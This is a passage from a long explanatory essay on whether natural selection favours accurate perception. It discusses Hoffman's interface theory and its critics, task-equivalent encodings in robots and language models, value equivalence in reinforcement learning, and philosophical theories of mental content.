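- **Fitness-only.** For each percept, the organism calculates the expected payoff, Σ P(w | x) f(w), over all the states that could have caused it. It then picks the territory with the highest expected payoff.

Suppose one pool smells of mud. This smell occurs at salinity levels 1, 6 and 11, which have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 given the smell. A second pool has a smell that occurs only at level 3. The Truth frog takes the first pool to be at level 6, where the payoff is 20, and prefers it to the second pool, where the payoff is 10. But the first pool's average payoff is only 0.4 × 20 = 8. The Fitness-only frog picks the second pool and gets 10.

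No rule that uses the same percepts can have a higher expected payoff than Fitness-only, because that is the quantity it maximises. The theorem is about how often its advantage is strict. One strategy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well against both types of opponent and better against at least one. In an infinitely large population, it then takes over. Hoffman states the result as follows: over all possible fitness functions and priors, the probability of strict dominance is at least

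(|X| − 3) ÷ (|X| − 1)

where |X| is the number of percepts. The bound is ⅓ for 4 percepts, 0.8 for 11 and 0.98 for 101. For two or three percepts it guarantees nothing. The theorem holds for any perceptual map and a very wide class of worlds, provided that the prior gives no probability to sets of states that have zero size.

The bound therefore counts combinations of fitness function and prior for which one decision rule beats another, not how many perceptions are false. In Prakash and colleagues' set-up, the two organisms have exactly the same percepts, although Hoffman describes the contest as between a strict interface strategy and a strategy that sees all of reality.

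Fitness-only, the winning strategy, also uses Bayes' rule to work out the probabilities of world states. These probabilities, P(w | x), are a belief state, and Fitness-only is the standard rule for acting on one. Truth keeps only the most probable state and discards the rest. The theorem shows that this usually reduces fitness, which is a good reason not to act on a single best guess, but it does not show that a successful animal's beliefs about the world are inaccurate.

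Hoffman could answer that an animal doesn't need to calculate beliefs. Evolution could give it one number for each percept, the expected payoff, and it could choose well without representing salinity. The journal version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), similarly describes the Fitness-only strategy as making no attempt to estimate the true state. But one number per percept is enough only while the payoffs stay the same. An animal that also eats, hides and looks for mates needs a different set of numbers for each activity, and a percept that suits one activity may be useless for another.

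### Percepts that leave the decision open

Salinity also matters to Berke and colleagues' frog when it is hungry, because the most nutritious fly larvae live in fresh water. Suppose that the payoff for feeding falls steadily from 20 at level 1 to 0 at level 11. The percepts that were best for laying eggs don't help the frog choose where to feed, because levels 4 to 8 have an average payoff of 10 and so do the other six levels. The frog can only choose at random. A frog that separates levels 1–3 from levels 4–11 averages 12.40. If the two frogs lay eggs and feed equally often, the one that preserves the order does better, with an average of 12.22 across both tasks against 11.95.

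In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, the philosopher Manolo Martínez studies a similar situation in which an animal has to combine two senses. In the model, a sender inside the animal detects a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the strength of a smell, and produces one of four signals. A receiver uses the signals to choose one of three resources. If the payoff follows a bell curve that peaks in the middle, the best order-preserving signals earn 0.48 on average and the best interface signals earn 0.67. This first result agrees with Hoffman.

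Martínez then adds a feature of real bark beetles, which choose trees by both smell and bark colour. In the model, the best strength of smell is 0.2 on a dark tree and 0.8 on a light one. Both kinds of tree are equally common, and only the receiver knows the bark colour. Signals tuned to one kind of tree earn 0.40, because they fail on the other. Signals that mark both 0.2 and 0.8 as good earn 0.44, because they mark a smell as good even when it suits only the other kind of tree. Signals that rank smells from weak to strong earn 0.66, because the receiver can pick the weakest smell on dark trees and the strongest on light ones.

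The sender can't signal how useful a tree is, because usefulness depends on something it doesn't know. It does best by reporting the smell and leaving the decision to the receiver. Part of the gain comes from the receiver, however, because the receiver that reads the interface signals ignores bark colour. The advantage disappears when the two peaks are close together, because the same smells are good on both kinds of tree.

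An animal may also need to know why its situation is bad. Angelucci, Fano and colleagues (2023), in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?*, credit this objection to a 2015 commentary by Anderson. Animals have to keep many quantities within limits, so they need to know whether they have too much or too little. Suppose our frog can swim upstream to fresher water or downstream to saltier water. If salt levels 1–3 and 9–11 look the same, it knows it should leave but not which way to go. Anderson's complaint, as Berke and colleagues summarise it, is about the neglect of adaptation within an animal's lifetime. In Hoffman's games, an organism takes a resource or leaves it, and only the next generation can adjust.

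This objection leaves the role of fitness intact. The frog benefits from telling fresh water from salty water because it needs to act differently in each. Hoffman accepts that payoffs depend on the action as well as the world. A percept tuned to the payoffs of both actions would therefore also distinguish the two kinds of water, which would make it more accurate about salinity.

Angelucci and colleagues object that environments change. Suppose sparrows feed on worms that evolve to be smaller. A sparrow whose vision is tuned to the old payoffs still treats the same number of worms as ideal and ends up underfed, whereas one that sees the worms' size can look for more or bigger ones. They also describe a model with two resources that rise and fall slightly out of step. A species that assesses the initial payoffs exactly does better at first, but one that keeps rough track of both resources does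 better in the long run. They call the model a sketch that needs further development.

Hoffman, Singh and Prakash had already replied to a similar point from the psychologist John Hummel in *Exploring the interface theory of perception*. They see no reason why an interface strategy couldn't adapt to new payoffs as quickly as a veridical one. But that depends on whether its percepts preserve the distinctions that the new payoffs require. Suppose the best salinity for eggs shifts from level 6 to level 3. A frog that separates low levels from high ones only has to start preferring the low ones. A frog that groups levels 4 to 8 can't solve the problem by preferring its other percept, which covers levels 9 to 11 as well as 1 to 3. By the data-processing inequality, no later learning can recover a distinction that the percept has lost. The percept itself has to change, and the frog will lag behind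 if percepts change only over generations.

### Evolving percepts for many goals

Berke and colleagues tested the effect of several goals using the same kind of simulation as Hoffman's group. The world contained 11 resources in a fixed order, and each of 1,000 agents saw every resource as either red or green. Only about 1% of the 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible colour assignments preserve the order. The agents started with random assignments, so nearly all began with non-veridical percepts.

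Each generation lasted 100 rounds. In each round, the agents chose among 2 to 11 of the resources, knowing the payoff function. Each agent worked out which colour had the higher expected payoff and took a resource of that colour. At the end of the generation, agents left copies in proportion to their total payoffs, and each of the 11 colours in a copy had a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching.

The payoff functions were smooth curves, and the researchers excluded any that only rose or only fell, since these would have favoured veridical percepts automatically. They varied the number of payoff functions that the agents might face, and ran each condition 1,000 times for 1,500 generations:

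| Number of payoff functions | Runs in which the most common percepts preserved the order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

With one payoff function, the result largely matched Hoffman's. In the few exceptions, the best resources were usually near one end of the range, so separating good from bad also happened to separate low from high. With 2,000 functions, 82% of the final agents split the range as evenly as possible, into groups of five and six resources. Another 11% split it nearly evenly, but with one resource at the end in the wrong colour.

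This is probably because the payoff functions were smooth, so neighbouring resources had similar payoffs under almost any of them. An agent therefore benefits from knowing that a resource is in the lower half, whatever its current goal is. Grouping the middle resources together helps only when they are much better or much worse than those at both ends.

The variety of an agent's goals matters at least as much for accuracy as their number. The researchers drew the table's payoff functions at random, and many were alike, so accuracy may not require the hundreds of goals that the table suggests. In a second set of simulations, they gave agents only two payoff functions and varied how much the curves overlapped. When the curves overlapped almost completely, about 10% of runs ended with veridical percepts. This rose to 91% when the overlap was about half, and to 100% when it was about a tenth.

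A "veridical" agent in these simulations perceives little detail. It splits 11 resources into groups of five and six, so it learns 0.99 of a possible 3.46 bits about which one it is looking at. An agent that groups the middle five together, and the other six separately, learns the same amount. The simulations show that selection can change which distinctions a percept makes, but not that it produces detailed perception, because every agent had only two percepts.

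The result depends on both the agents having many goals and their percepts being unable to change with the goal. If an animal had only one goal, percepts tuned to that goal would be best, so Berke and colleagues accept that Hoffman's theory may fit animals with very few goals, perhaps including the dung beetle. If percepts could change, an animal with many goals could use one interface while feeding and another while laying eggs.

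Berke and colleagues defend the second assumption by pointing to visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look different in length even after we measure them. Vision seems to work without access to much of what we know and want. Some experiments suggested otherwise. In one, hills looked steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks. But the effect vanished when the experimenters gave people another explanation for the backpack, which suggests that participants had been guessing the experiment's purpose. The issue is still controversial, and Berke and colleagues present their argument as conditional on this assumption.

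Singh and Prakash suggest a way round the assumption, in which evolution sorts an animal's fitness functions into groups of similar ones and builds a separate representation for each group. The animal can have several of these representations at once, so none has to change with the goal. Berke and colleagues similarly concede that interface percepts can return if a perceiver has more perceptual dimensions than tasks, because each dimension can then specialise in one task. They argue that their result should hold when tasks far outnumber dimensions, but they did not simulate this.

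The disagreement is therefore partly about how many independent goals and representations an animal has. Humans use what they see for an enormous range of purposes, including ones their ancestors never had, so a separate representation for each is implausible. But nobody has counted the goals or representations of a human or a frog. Singh and Prakash also say that when a payoff depends on several features of the world at once, the best percepts in their simulations generally mix those features so that they can't be recovered. An animal might then have a percept that combines a ball's size and brightness, and be unable to work out either from it.

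### What would make a percept false

All these simulations equate accuracy with preserving order, which is questionable. The frog that groups salinity levels 4 to 8 has a percept that tracks without error whether the water's salinity is in that range. Whether it also misrepresents the water depends on what the percept represents, which the simulations don't establish.

The same problem arises with one of Hoffman's favourite examples, the male jewel beetles in Australia that try to mate with a type of beer bottle, apparently because its shiny brown glass resembles a female's wing cases. Hoffman and his colleagues take this as evidence that the beetles rely on a useful trick instead of accurate information. Martínez reports an objection by the philosopher Jonathan Cohen, who argued that the beetle may correctly represent a shiny brown surface. Its perception would then be accurate, and its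 only mistake would be to treat everything shiny and brown as a mate. To choose between these readings, we would need a theory of content, such as teleosemantics, which bases a state's content on what the state is for.

On the interface theory no perception is true, so Hoffman can't explain illusions as departures from the truth. He defines an illusion as a perception that most normal perceivers have in unusual contexts and that fails to guide adaptive behaviour. A drawing of a cube is an illusion because it looks like something we could grasp, but we can't. The definition also covers the beetle, since trying to mate with a bottle produces no offspring. But it implies that a helpful mistake is never an illusion. If someone sees a cliff as higher than it is and stays safely away from the edge, the definition gives us no reason to call this an illusion.

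### Whether perception uses the wrong terms

Hoffman's boldest claim is that the predicates of perception, such as space, time, shape and physical object, are the wrong terms for describing reality. This goes further than saying that we make errors about salinity or distance. Someone who thinks that a computer file is green is wrong to attribute any colour to it. Hoffman thinks that we make the same mistake when we believe that a snake has a shape and position even when nobody perceives it.

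One objection is that people have landed spacecraft on Mars, which would be surprising if their ideas of space were wrong. Hoffman replies with the Invention of Symmetry Theorem. According to this theorem, an agent's perceptions can have a rich structure, such as three-dimensional space, and change in perfectly predictable ways when the agent acts, even if the world lacks that structure. The agent's successful predictions imply only that the world has at least a certain number of states.

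The endless corridor of alternating colours, which looks the same to the robot as colouring B, is an example. The colour the robot sees repeats every two moves, but the robot never returns to a place it has left.

As with the brain in a vat, this shows only that a successful agent can't deduce the world's structure from its perceptions, not that the world probably lacks the structure the agent perceives. The robot's perceptions are still connected to the world, since they track whether the robot is an odd or even number of steps from where it started.

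Most of the replies to Hoffman don't address this claim. Martínez, Angelucci and colleagues, and Berke and colleagues all begin with a world that contains quantities such as smells, worms or ordered resources, and ask whether selection favours percepts that preserve those quantities. They give good reasons to reject the claim that selection always drives such percepts to extinction, but someone could accept all their results and still doubt that smells and worms belong to objective reality. Hoffman's simulations have the same limitation, because they also begin with quantities of resources and test only how agents perceive them. The theorem allows world states of almost any kind, but it compares two ways of choosing and doesn't show which terms describe those states correctly.

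Hummel argues in a commentary that if reality is entirely beyond our grasp, we can never know whether the interface theory is true. Singh and Prakash answer that no scientific theory can be proved and that theirs makes predictions that could fail. It predicts, for example, that physicists will replace space-time with something more fundamental, and that no object has a definite position when nobody observes it. Hoffman says that quantum experiments have repeatedly confirmed the second prediction. But physicists disagree about how to interpret those experiments, and in one interpretation, Bohmian mechanics, particles always have definite positions.

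Another objection to the claim is that the theory undermines its own evidence. Evolutionary biology describes organisms, DNA and food, which are physical objects in space and time. If these are only icons, as the theory holds, it is unclear how evolution can support the theory. Hoffman replies that the argument needs only the abstract core of evolution (variation, selection and retention), which applies to things of any kind. He says we can discard the rest of biology once we have used it to discover this core.

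The abstract core of evolutionary theory is that whatever reproduces more successfully will spread, which doesn't determine the payoffs real perceivers have faced. Hoffman's group gives a biological and a mathematical reason for thinking that payoffs rarely rise steadily with a quantity. The biological reason is that bodies need neither too much nor too little water and salt, but this relies on ordinary descriptions of bodies, which we would have to give up under their own theory. They also argue that functions that only rise or only fall are a tiny fraction of all possible functions. This avoids biology but assumes that we can treat payoff functions as random draws from all possible functions. Martínez notes that the philosopher Cailin O'Connor rejected a similar assumption in 2014, that payoffs have little to do with the structure of the world. Berke and colleagues point out that if neighbouring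 levels of a quantity had unrelated payoffs, perceiving that quantity would be useless.

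## Which distinctions a set of tasks forces an agent to keep

In the frog simulations, a percept counted as accurate if it preserved the order of the salt levels. Many worlds have no natural order, so a more general approach is to ask which world states an agent must tell apart to do its tasks. Two world states are task-equivalent, relative to a set of tasks, if no task in the set requires the agent to tell them apart. For a driver who only has to decide whether to stop, a red light with a cracked lens is task-equivalent to an intact red light, but not to a green one.

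States that are equivalent for a task can still look different. The driver, for example, can see the crack but has no use for it. The robot in colouring B, by contrast, can't detect the difference between room 1 and room 3, though it might have a use for it.

### More information, lower score

Suppose that the robot has to press its left button in rooms 1 and 2 and its right button in rooms 3 and 4. To leave sensors aside for the moment, suppose also that a display shows the robot its room number, but that it can store only a code that groups some rooms together. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues compare two codes for a task of this form:

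| Code | Information about the room | Information about the correct button | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2}, {3, 4} | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |
| {1, 3}, {2}, {4} | 1.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 75% |

The second code identifies rooms 2 and 4 exactly. But it makes the robot press the same button in rooms 1 and 3, and that button is wrong in one of them.

Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues scored all 15 possible codes on this task and on two others, one that separates odd rooms from even ones and one that separates rooms 1 and 4 from rooms 2 and 3. They made 243 comparisons between codes with different amounts of information about the room. In 57 of these, the code with more information about the room had no more information about the correct answer.

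Refining a code means splitting its groups without merging any. The extra information this adds never lowers the robot's best possible score. If the robot splits {3, 4} into {3} and {4}, for example, it can still press the right button in both rooms. The researchers checked all 135 refinements, and the finer code had a higher best score in 90 of them and the same best score in the other 45. The second code in the table isn't a refinement of the first. It does worse because it merges rooms 1 and 3, which the task treats differently, and separating rooms 1 and 2 doesn't make up for this because the task treats them alike.

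This assumes that the robot uses the best rule for each code and that there is no penalty for storing distinctions. If each stored bit is penalized, splitting {3, 4} is wasteful because it adds information without improving the score. Even a distinction that improves the score can be not worth storing. A robot that stores nothing scores 50%, while one that only separates room 4 from the rest scores 75% and stores 0.81 bits. The second robot does better overall only if the penalty per bit is less than about 0.31 points, where a perfect score is worth 1 point.

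Adding tasks can increase the number of distinctions a perfect code needs, but never reduce it. The code {1, 2}, {3, 4} scores 50% on separating odd rooms from even ones. To do both tasks perfectly, the robot has to distinguish all four rooms, because every pair of rooms requires different answers in at least one of the tasks. The third task then requires no new distinctions, so the robot only has to learn a new rule for using the code.

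### What the robot has to remember

Without the display, the robot has to work out its location from the colours it sees, so its code is now a memory that it updates after every move. In colouring A, the robot needs only the current colour for the task "stop on red".

Now add a second task, "stop in room 3", so that the robot may receive either instruction at any time. The current colour is no longer enough, but once the robot has located itself by finding the red room, three memory states are sufficient: "room 1", "room 3" and "room 2 or 4". In rooms 2 and 4 the right action is the same for both tasks, which is to keep moving. The memory changes as follows when the robot moves (if it stays, nothing changes):

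| Memory before the move | If it then sees red | If it then sees white |
|---|---|---|
| room 1 | cannot happen | room 2 or 4 |
| room 2 or 4 | room 1 | room 3 |
| room 3 | cannot happen | room 2 or 4 |

When the robot leaves room 1, it has enough information to know that it is now in room 2, but it stores only "room 2 or 4". This does no harm, because a move from room 2 leads to a white room and a move from room 4 leads to the red one, so the robot can tell where it is from the next color it sees.

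An agent's memory has to contain enough information to update itself as well as to choose the right actions. If "stop in room 3" were the only task, the robot would need only two actions, staying in room 3 and moving everywhere else, but it would need more than two memory states. A robot that remembered only "not in room 3", then moved and saw white, could be in room 2 or room 3. To tell which, it has to remember whether it has just left room 1, even though it moves in room 1 just as it does in rooms 2 and 4.

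If we add a third task, "stop in room 2", the robot has to treat rooms 2 and 4 differently, so it needs all four memory states. Its memory then cycles through rooms 1, 2, 3 and 4 as it moves. Since its moves never fail, it no longer needs its colour sensor, which it used with three memory states to recover the distinction it had discarded.

### Merging only task-equivalent states

*Between Interface and Truth* (Dalla Riva, 2026) proves a general version of this result for perception. An encoding assigns a percept to each world state. The encoding stays the same for every task, but the agent can use the percepts differently in each one. A task assigns a number f(w) to each world state w, which the agent has to estimate from its percept. The agent's loss is the average squared error over all tasks, weighted by how often they occur or how much they matter.

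To calculate this loss, we need to know how differently the tasks treat each pair of states:

σ²(w₁, w₂) = average over tasks of (f(w₁) − f(w₂))²

Two states are task-equivalent if σ² is zero. If an encoding merges only two states, with probabilities p₁ and p₂, its loss is

[p₁p₂ ÷ (p₁ + p₂)] × σ²(w₁, w₂)

For larger groups, the loss is a similar sum over all the merged pairs. No term in the sum can be negative, so the terms can't cancel, and an encoding has zero loss exactly when it merges only task-equivalent states. Dalla Riva calls such an encoding ecologically veridical.

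For example, suppose that the robot has to answer either "Is this room 1?" or "Is this room 3?", equally often, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

| Rooms merged | σ² | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.125 |

Merging rooms 1 and 3 is the worst choice because both questions distinguish them.

If an agent has too few percepts for all the distinctions that matter, it does best to give up those that affect its loss least. Suppose the robot has only three percepts, and we also ask "Is this room 2?" but only one time in ten. Merging rooms 2 and 4 now increases the loss slightly, but it is still the best option. Similarly, Dalla Riva expects a bird of prey to see movement in finer detail than the texture of still objects, if catching prey is most of what matters to it.

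This result allows the kind of encoding Hoffman describes for a single task, which groups very fresh water with very salty water. It also explains why Berke and colleagues found more accurate percepts with many tasks. But "ecologically veridical" is a weaker standard than preserving the world's structure, because an encoding can meet it while omitting any difference that the animal's tasks never depend on.

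Also, the theorem describes the best encoding, which evolution may not find. Dalla Riva's model of evolution guarantees only that a population approaches the best encoding that mutations can reach from where it starts.

### The price of a merger in next-token prediction

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, treats each context (the text so far) as a task. W is the world state, C is the context and Y is the next token. The model encodes the world state as X = p(W), and p may give different states the same code. The loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability the model gave the actual next token.

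If the code merges several world states, the best prediction is the average of their next-token probabilities, weighted by how likely each state is. The loss is then the uncertainty about the token that remains once the model knows the context and the code:

L*(p) = H(Y | C, X)

We can split this uncertainty into the part that knowing the world state would remove and the part that it would not:

H(Y | C, X) = I(Y; W | C, X) + H(Y | C, X, W)

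The world state determines the code, so knowing X adds nothing once we know W, and we can drop it from the last term:

L*(p) = H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X)

The first term is the irreducible entropy, the uncertainty that would remain even given the world state. The second is the information about the world that the code discarded and that would have helped predict the next token. This second term is zero exactly when all the states in each group give the same next-token probabilities in practically every training context.

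The same formula applies if the robot has to predict its next colour reading. Suppose it is in colouring A, its sensor is right nine times in ten, and it is about to move. If it knows its room, the uncertainty about the next reading is 0.47 bits, all of it due to the sensor. If its memory merges rooms 2 and 4, then in either room it has to treat red and white as equally likely, and the uncertainty is 1 bit. Merging them therefore adds 0.53 bits of uncertainty in those two rooms, or about 0.27 bits on average over all four.

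The robot can merge rooms 2 and 3 and still predict colours, since a move from either leads to a white room. For the tasks of stopping in rooms 1 and 3, it could merge rooms 2 and 4 instead. A robot that has to do both kinds of task must keep room 2 separate from rooms 3 and 4.

### Which distinctions disappear first

The prediction loss alone doesn't make a model discard anything. A code that separates all the world states does as well as one that merges the task-equivalent ones. Dalla Riva therefore adds a penalty for complexity, equal to the entropy of the code multiplied by a number β. Splitting a group into parts A and B is then worthwhile if

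predictive gain > β × h(λ)

Here λ is the share of the group's probability that belongs to A, and h(λ) = −λ log₂ λ − (1 − λ) log₂ (1 − λ) is the average number of bits needed to record which part the world is in. The predictive gain is the average information that this record provides about the next token.

Distinguishing room 2 from room 4 improves prediction by 0.53 bits and adds 1 bit to the code, so the robot keeps the distinction if β is below 0.53. Suppose the robot moves only one time in ten and otherwise stays put. Staying gives the same colours in both rooms, so the average improvement drops to 0.053 bits, and β must be below 0.053. The inequality doesn't include the probability of being in room 2 or room 4, because a record that the robot rarely needs also adds little to the average length of its code. The threshold depends on how often the distinction improves a prediction when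 the robot is in one of those rooms, and by how much.

As β rises, the distinctions with the smallest gain relative to their penalty should therefore disappear first. Dalla Riva checked this with translations of Dante's *Commedia* in seven languages and the *Communist Manifesto* in ten. The world state was the language, the contexts were the first few characters of a passage, and the task was to predict what came next. As β increased, the best codes merged languages in the predicted order for the *Commedia* and departed from that order once for the *Manifesto*. Dalla Riva calculated these codes exactly rather than training networks to find them. It is still unknown whether ordinary training applies a penalty of this kind, and how strong it is.

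Dalla Riva also trained small transformers on a textbook's program code in Lisp, a programming language that uses a great many brackets. Every opening bracket in valid Lisp needs a closing one. In some of the training text, the brackets had been deleted. The models learned only to predict the next token, and nobody told them which passages had balanced brackets. The test was whether they found valid code more predictable than the same code with its brackets shuffled:

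| Share of the code that kept its brackets | Advantage for valid code |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.002 |
| 10% | 0.46 |
| 100% | 0.78 |

Even a small share of bracketed code made a model sensitive to bracket structure, although learning that structure helped mostly on the test rather than on the training text. The 0% result is less informative than it looks, because those models had never seen a bracket and so could not learn about the symbols, let alone how they pair up.

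### Why a model can be optimal in training and fail on a new task

The simplest code with no excess loss in training merges every pair of task-equivalent states. If a new task requires distinguishing two of the merged states, the code will fail on it. For example, a robot with the three-state memory does its original two tasks perfectly, but it can't reliably stop in room 2 when asked, because its memory doesn't distinguish room 2 from room 4.

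An agent can also fail on a new task even if its representation keeps every distinction the task requires. Suppose a robot distinguishes all four rooms and has learned to press the left button in rooms 1 and 2. If it applies the same rule to separate odd rooms from even ones, it gets only half the answers right. It can correct this by learning a new rule, without changing its representation. The failure alone doesn't show whether the distinction is missing or unused.

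Dalla Riva similarly separates what prompting can do for a language model from what further training can do. Letting a model write out intermediate steps may help it use a distinction that it already makes. But if its predictions are the same for two world states after every possible prompt, prompting can't separate them. Further training can, provided that the new tasks reward the distinction strongly enough. Suppose that a model learns to distinguish two states only if the average difference between them across its training tasks exceeds 0.05. If the difference is 0.01 under the original tasks and 0.41 under the new ones, the new tasks have to make up more than a tenth of the mixture.

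In another experiment, Dalla Riva trained small transformers on English, French and German text. The models predicted Italian and Finnish less well, and the Voynich manuscript, which is in an undeciphered script, worse still. Their predictions also differed more from one another as the text became less familiar. The theory allows for this, since models whose predictions match on every training context can still differ on new text. But almost any account of learning predicts worse performance on unfamiliar languages. The experiment doesn't show that the models had merged particular world states, or that such mergers caused the errors.

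### Rewards, values and goals

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise its total reward, has its own methods for deciding what to ignore. One is a version of bisimulation that compares immediate rewards instead of observations.

Suppose the robot gets a reward at every step it begins in room 1 or room 3. Reward-based bisimulation merges rooms 1 and 3, and merges rooms 2 and 4, even in colouring A, where the robot can tell all four apart. The method discards any difference that never affects rewards, such as a picture on the wall or, in this case, the wall's colour.

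However, the method keeps more distinctions than the robot needs to act well. If only room 3 gives a reward, the method keeps all four rooms separate. Room 2 is one move from the reward and room 4 is three moves away, so the rewards arrive at different times. The three-state memory merges these two rooms because the best action in both is to move.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, simplify the agent's model of the world instead of grouping its states. Many planning methods start with a function v that estimates the long-term value of each state, and improve it again and again with an update of this form:

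(new v)(s) = average of [r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

The average is over the actions a that the agent's policy might choose and the next states s′ that might follow. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and functions if they always produce the same updates.

Suppose v is 0 in room 1, 5 in rooms 2 and 4, and 10 in room 3. A move from room 3 leads to room 4, which is worth 5. A false model might predict that the same move takes the robot to room 1 or leaves it in room 3, with equal probability. The average value is also 5, so the update is the same. The robot can therefore plan with v using a model that is completely wrong about where it will go.

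A second function can reveal the error. If v is 1 in room 4 and 0 everywhere else, the true model gives 1 and the false one gives 0. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of equivalent models shrinks as we add policies and functions, until only the true model is left, if the agent can represent it. For four rooms and two actions, two policies and four functions are enough, provided none of them is a combination of the others.

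Value equivalence thus discards any detail of the world's behaviour that makes no difference to the chosen calculations. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) contrasts this with the usual ways of learning a model, which don't depend on what the model is for and may capture irrelevant details.

Grimm and colleagues tested the difference on three simple problems, including finding a way through four connected rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. They trained some models to fit the observed transitions as closely as possible and others to match value updates. The models trained to match value updates generally led to better decisions, especially when the models had to be very simple. Grimm and colleagues suggest the same principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games with a model trained to predict values and good moves.

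Both methods start from a set of world states and a reward. *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2023) starts instead from the agent's experiences, which are sequences of observations and actions. It defines a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, and groups distributions that the agent ranks equally into a single "telic state". Telic states therefore discard any difference between experiences that doesn't affect the ranking.

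Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, give the example of someone walking to a park. If they only want to get there, all routes belong to one telic state. If they also want a coffee on the way, the routes split into those that pass their favourite café and those that don't.

The 2023 paper applies the idea to rats that smelled an odour and then poked their noses into one of two wells for a sugary liquid. The odour indicated whether the left well, the right well or both would provide it. Amir and colleagues assumed that a rat's goal was a weighted combination of large portions, short delays and pokes to one side, and looked for the weights that best matched its behaviour. The weights on portion size and delay were larger than for simulated rats that chose at random, but the weight on side was not. The fitted weights describe what the rats preferred,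 but don't show whether their brains grouped experiences in the same way.

Experiences that are equally good so far can also require different expectations. Suppose two rats have the same score and have both just poked the left well. If one smelled the odour for "either well" and the other smelled the odour for "right well", only the first will get liquid. The goal doesn't depend on odours, so both histories belong to the same telic state, and a rat has to remember more than that state to predict what happens next.

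### What tasks cannot add

Dalla Riva's theorem about percepts allows the encoding to be any function of the world state, and Grimm and colleagues assume that the agent can see the state. But the memory of an agent with limited sensors can separate two world states only if they can lead to different histories.

In colouring B, we could reward the robot for stopping in room 3 and penalise it for stopping in room 1. The two rooms would no longer be task-equivalent, but every memory the robot could build from its observations would still merge them. The best it could do is stop in a red room and be right half the time. Similarly, if the sensory filter in Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues' model merges rooms 1 and 3, and also rooms 2 and 4, then no code can separate rooms 1 and 2 from rooms 3 and 4 with better than 50% accuracy.

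Training on text can make a language model keep a distinction only if text reveals it. Dalla Riva calls two world states linguistically equivalent if they give the same next-token probabilities in every possible context. No amount of training text can make a model separate such states. Images or other kinds of data might, because linguistically equivalent states may still look different.

A task can affect which observations an agent collects. In colouring A, a robot that must stop in room 3 has a reason to walk until it finds the red room, and the walk provides the information it lacked. Over a longer period, selection can also favour new sensors, such as a thermometer that lets the robot tell room 1 from a colder room 3 in colouring B.

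## Content from correlation and from function

An agent's observations and tasks affect which differences its internal states track, but they don't determine what those states are about, because one state can track several things at once.

Suppose the robot is in colouring A, where only room 1 is red, and its memory is a counter. The counter goes to 1 whenever the sensor detects red, and each move the robot makes into a white room adds one. As long as nobody interferes, the reading equals the room number. Room 3 contains a charger. At first the robot stopped at random readings, but after it happened to stop at "3" and recharged, it kept stopping at that reading. Then somebody carries it from room 3 to room 4. Room 4 is also white, and the robot didn't move there itself, so the counter still reads "3". The robot therefore stays in room 4 and doesn't recharge.

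Whether the counter is now wrong depends on its content. "3" is false if it means "I am in room 3", but still true if it means "I have made two moves since I last saw red". Until the accident, both were true whenever the counter read "3", so the robot's earlier history fits either interpretation. The content about moves and red readings is proximal, meaning that it concerns the robot's own sensors and actions. The content about the room is distal, meaning that it concerns something further away that those readings depend on.

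If an engineer had designed the counter to display room numbers, that might be enough to make it represent them, just as a clock represents the time because it was designed to. Animals have no designer, so philosophers have looked for something else that could give an internal state its content.

### Why correlation leaves no room for error

The simplest proposal is that a state means whatever it reliably goes with. The philosopher Fred Dretske developed this idea in 1981. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives a later version of the definition, in which an internal state R indicates a condition C if and only if

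- C obtains, and
- P(C | R) = 1, provided that certain background conditions hold.

If one of the background conditions is that nobody carries the robot, then a reading of "3" in room 3 indicates room 3. After the accident, the reading no longer indicates room 3, but it doesn't falsely indicate it either, because by definition nothing can indicate what isn't the case. Dretske accepted this and concluded that representing something must be different from indicating it.

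Simple causal theories have the same trouble. Suppose a thought means "cat" if and only if its cause is always a cat. If a small fox makes Joan think "cat", her thought must mean something like "cat or small fox", so she made no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The brain area that responds to both faces and electrical outlets raises it too.

It doesn't help to look for the condition that correlates best with the state. Suppose that one in every hundred readings of "3" occurs in room 4, after somebody has carried the robot there:

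| Condition | Probability when the counter reads "3" |
|---|---|
| The robot is in room 3 | 0.99 |
| The robot is in room 3 or room 4 | 1 |
| The robot has made two moves since it last saw red | 1 |

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) points out that a disjunction is always at least as probable as either of its parts, and that a brain state usually correlates most strongly with other brain states. Taking a state's content to be whatever it correlates with most strongly therefore tends to leave little room for misrepresentation.

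Dretske later proposed that a state means whatever it indicated when the animal learned to act on it. Buckner, in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, presents a dilemma for this idea. If the correlation during learning had to be perfect, an animal can misrepresent only after it leaves the environment in which it learned. But real animals make mistakes while they learn, and may go on learning all their lives. If a weaker correlation is enough, many conditions qualify as what the state means. A bird's internal state may have correlated to some degree with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark specks, all of which were associated with getting food.

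### Choosing between near and distant causes

In 1987 Fodor proposed another way to separate a state's content from its mistaken causes. Foxes can make Joan think "cat" only because cats do, so if cats stopped making her think it, foxes would stop too. But if Joan learned to recognise foxes, cats would still make her think "cat". The thought is about cats because the link with foxes depends on the link with cats and not the other way round. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence.

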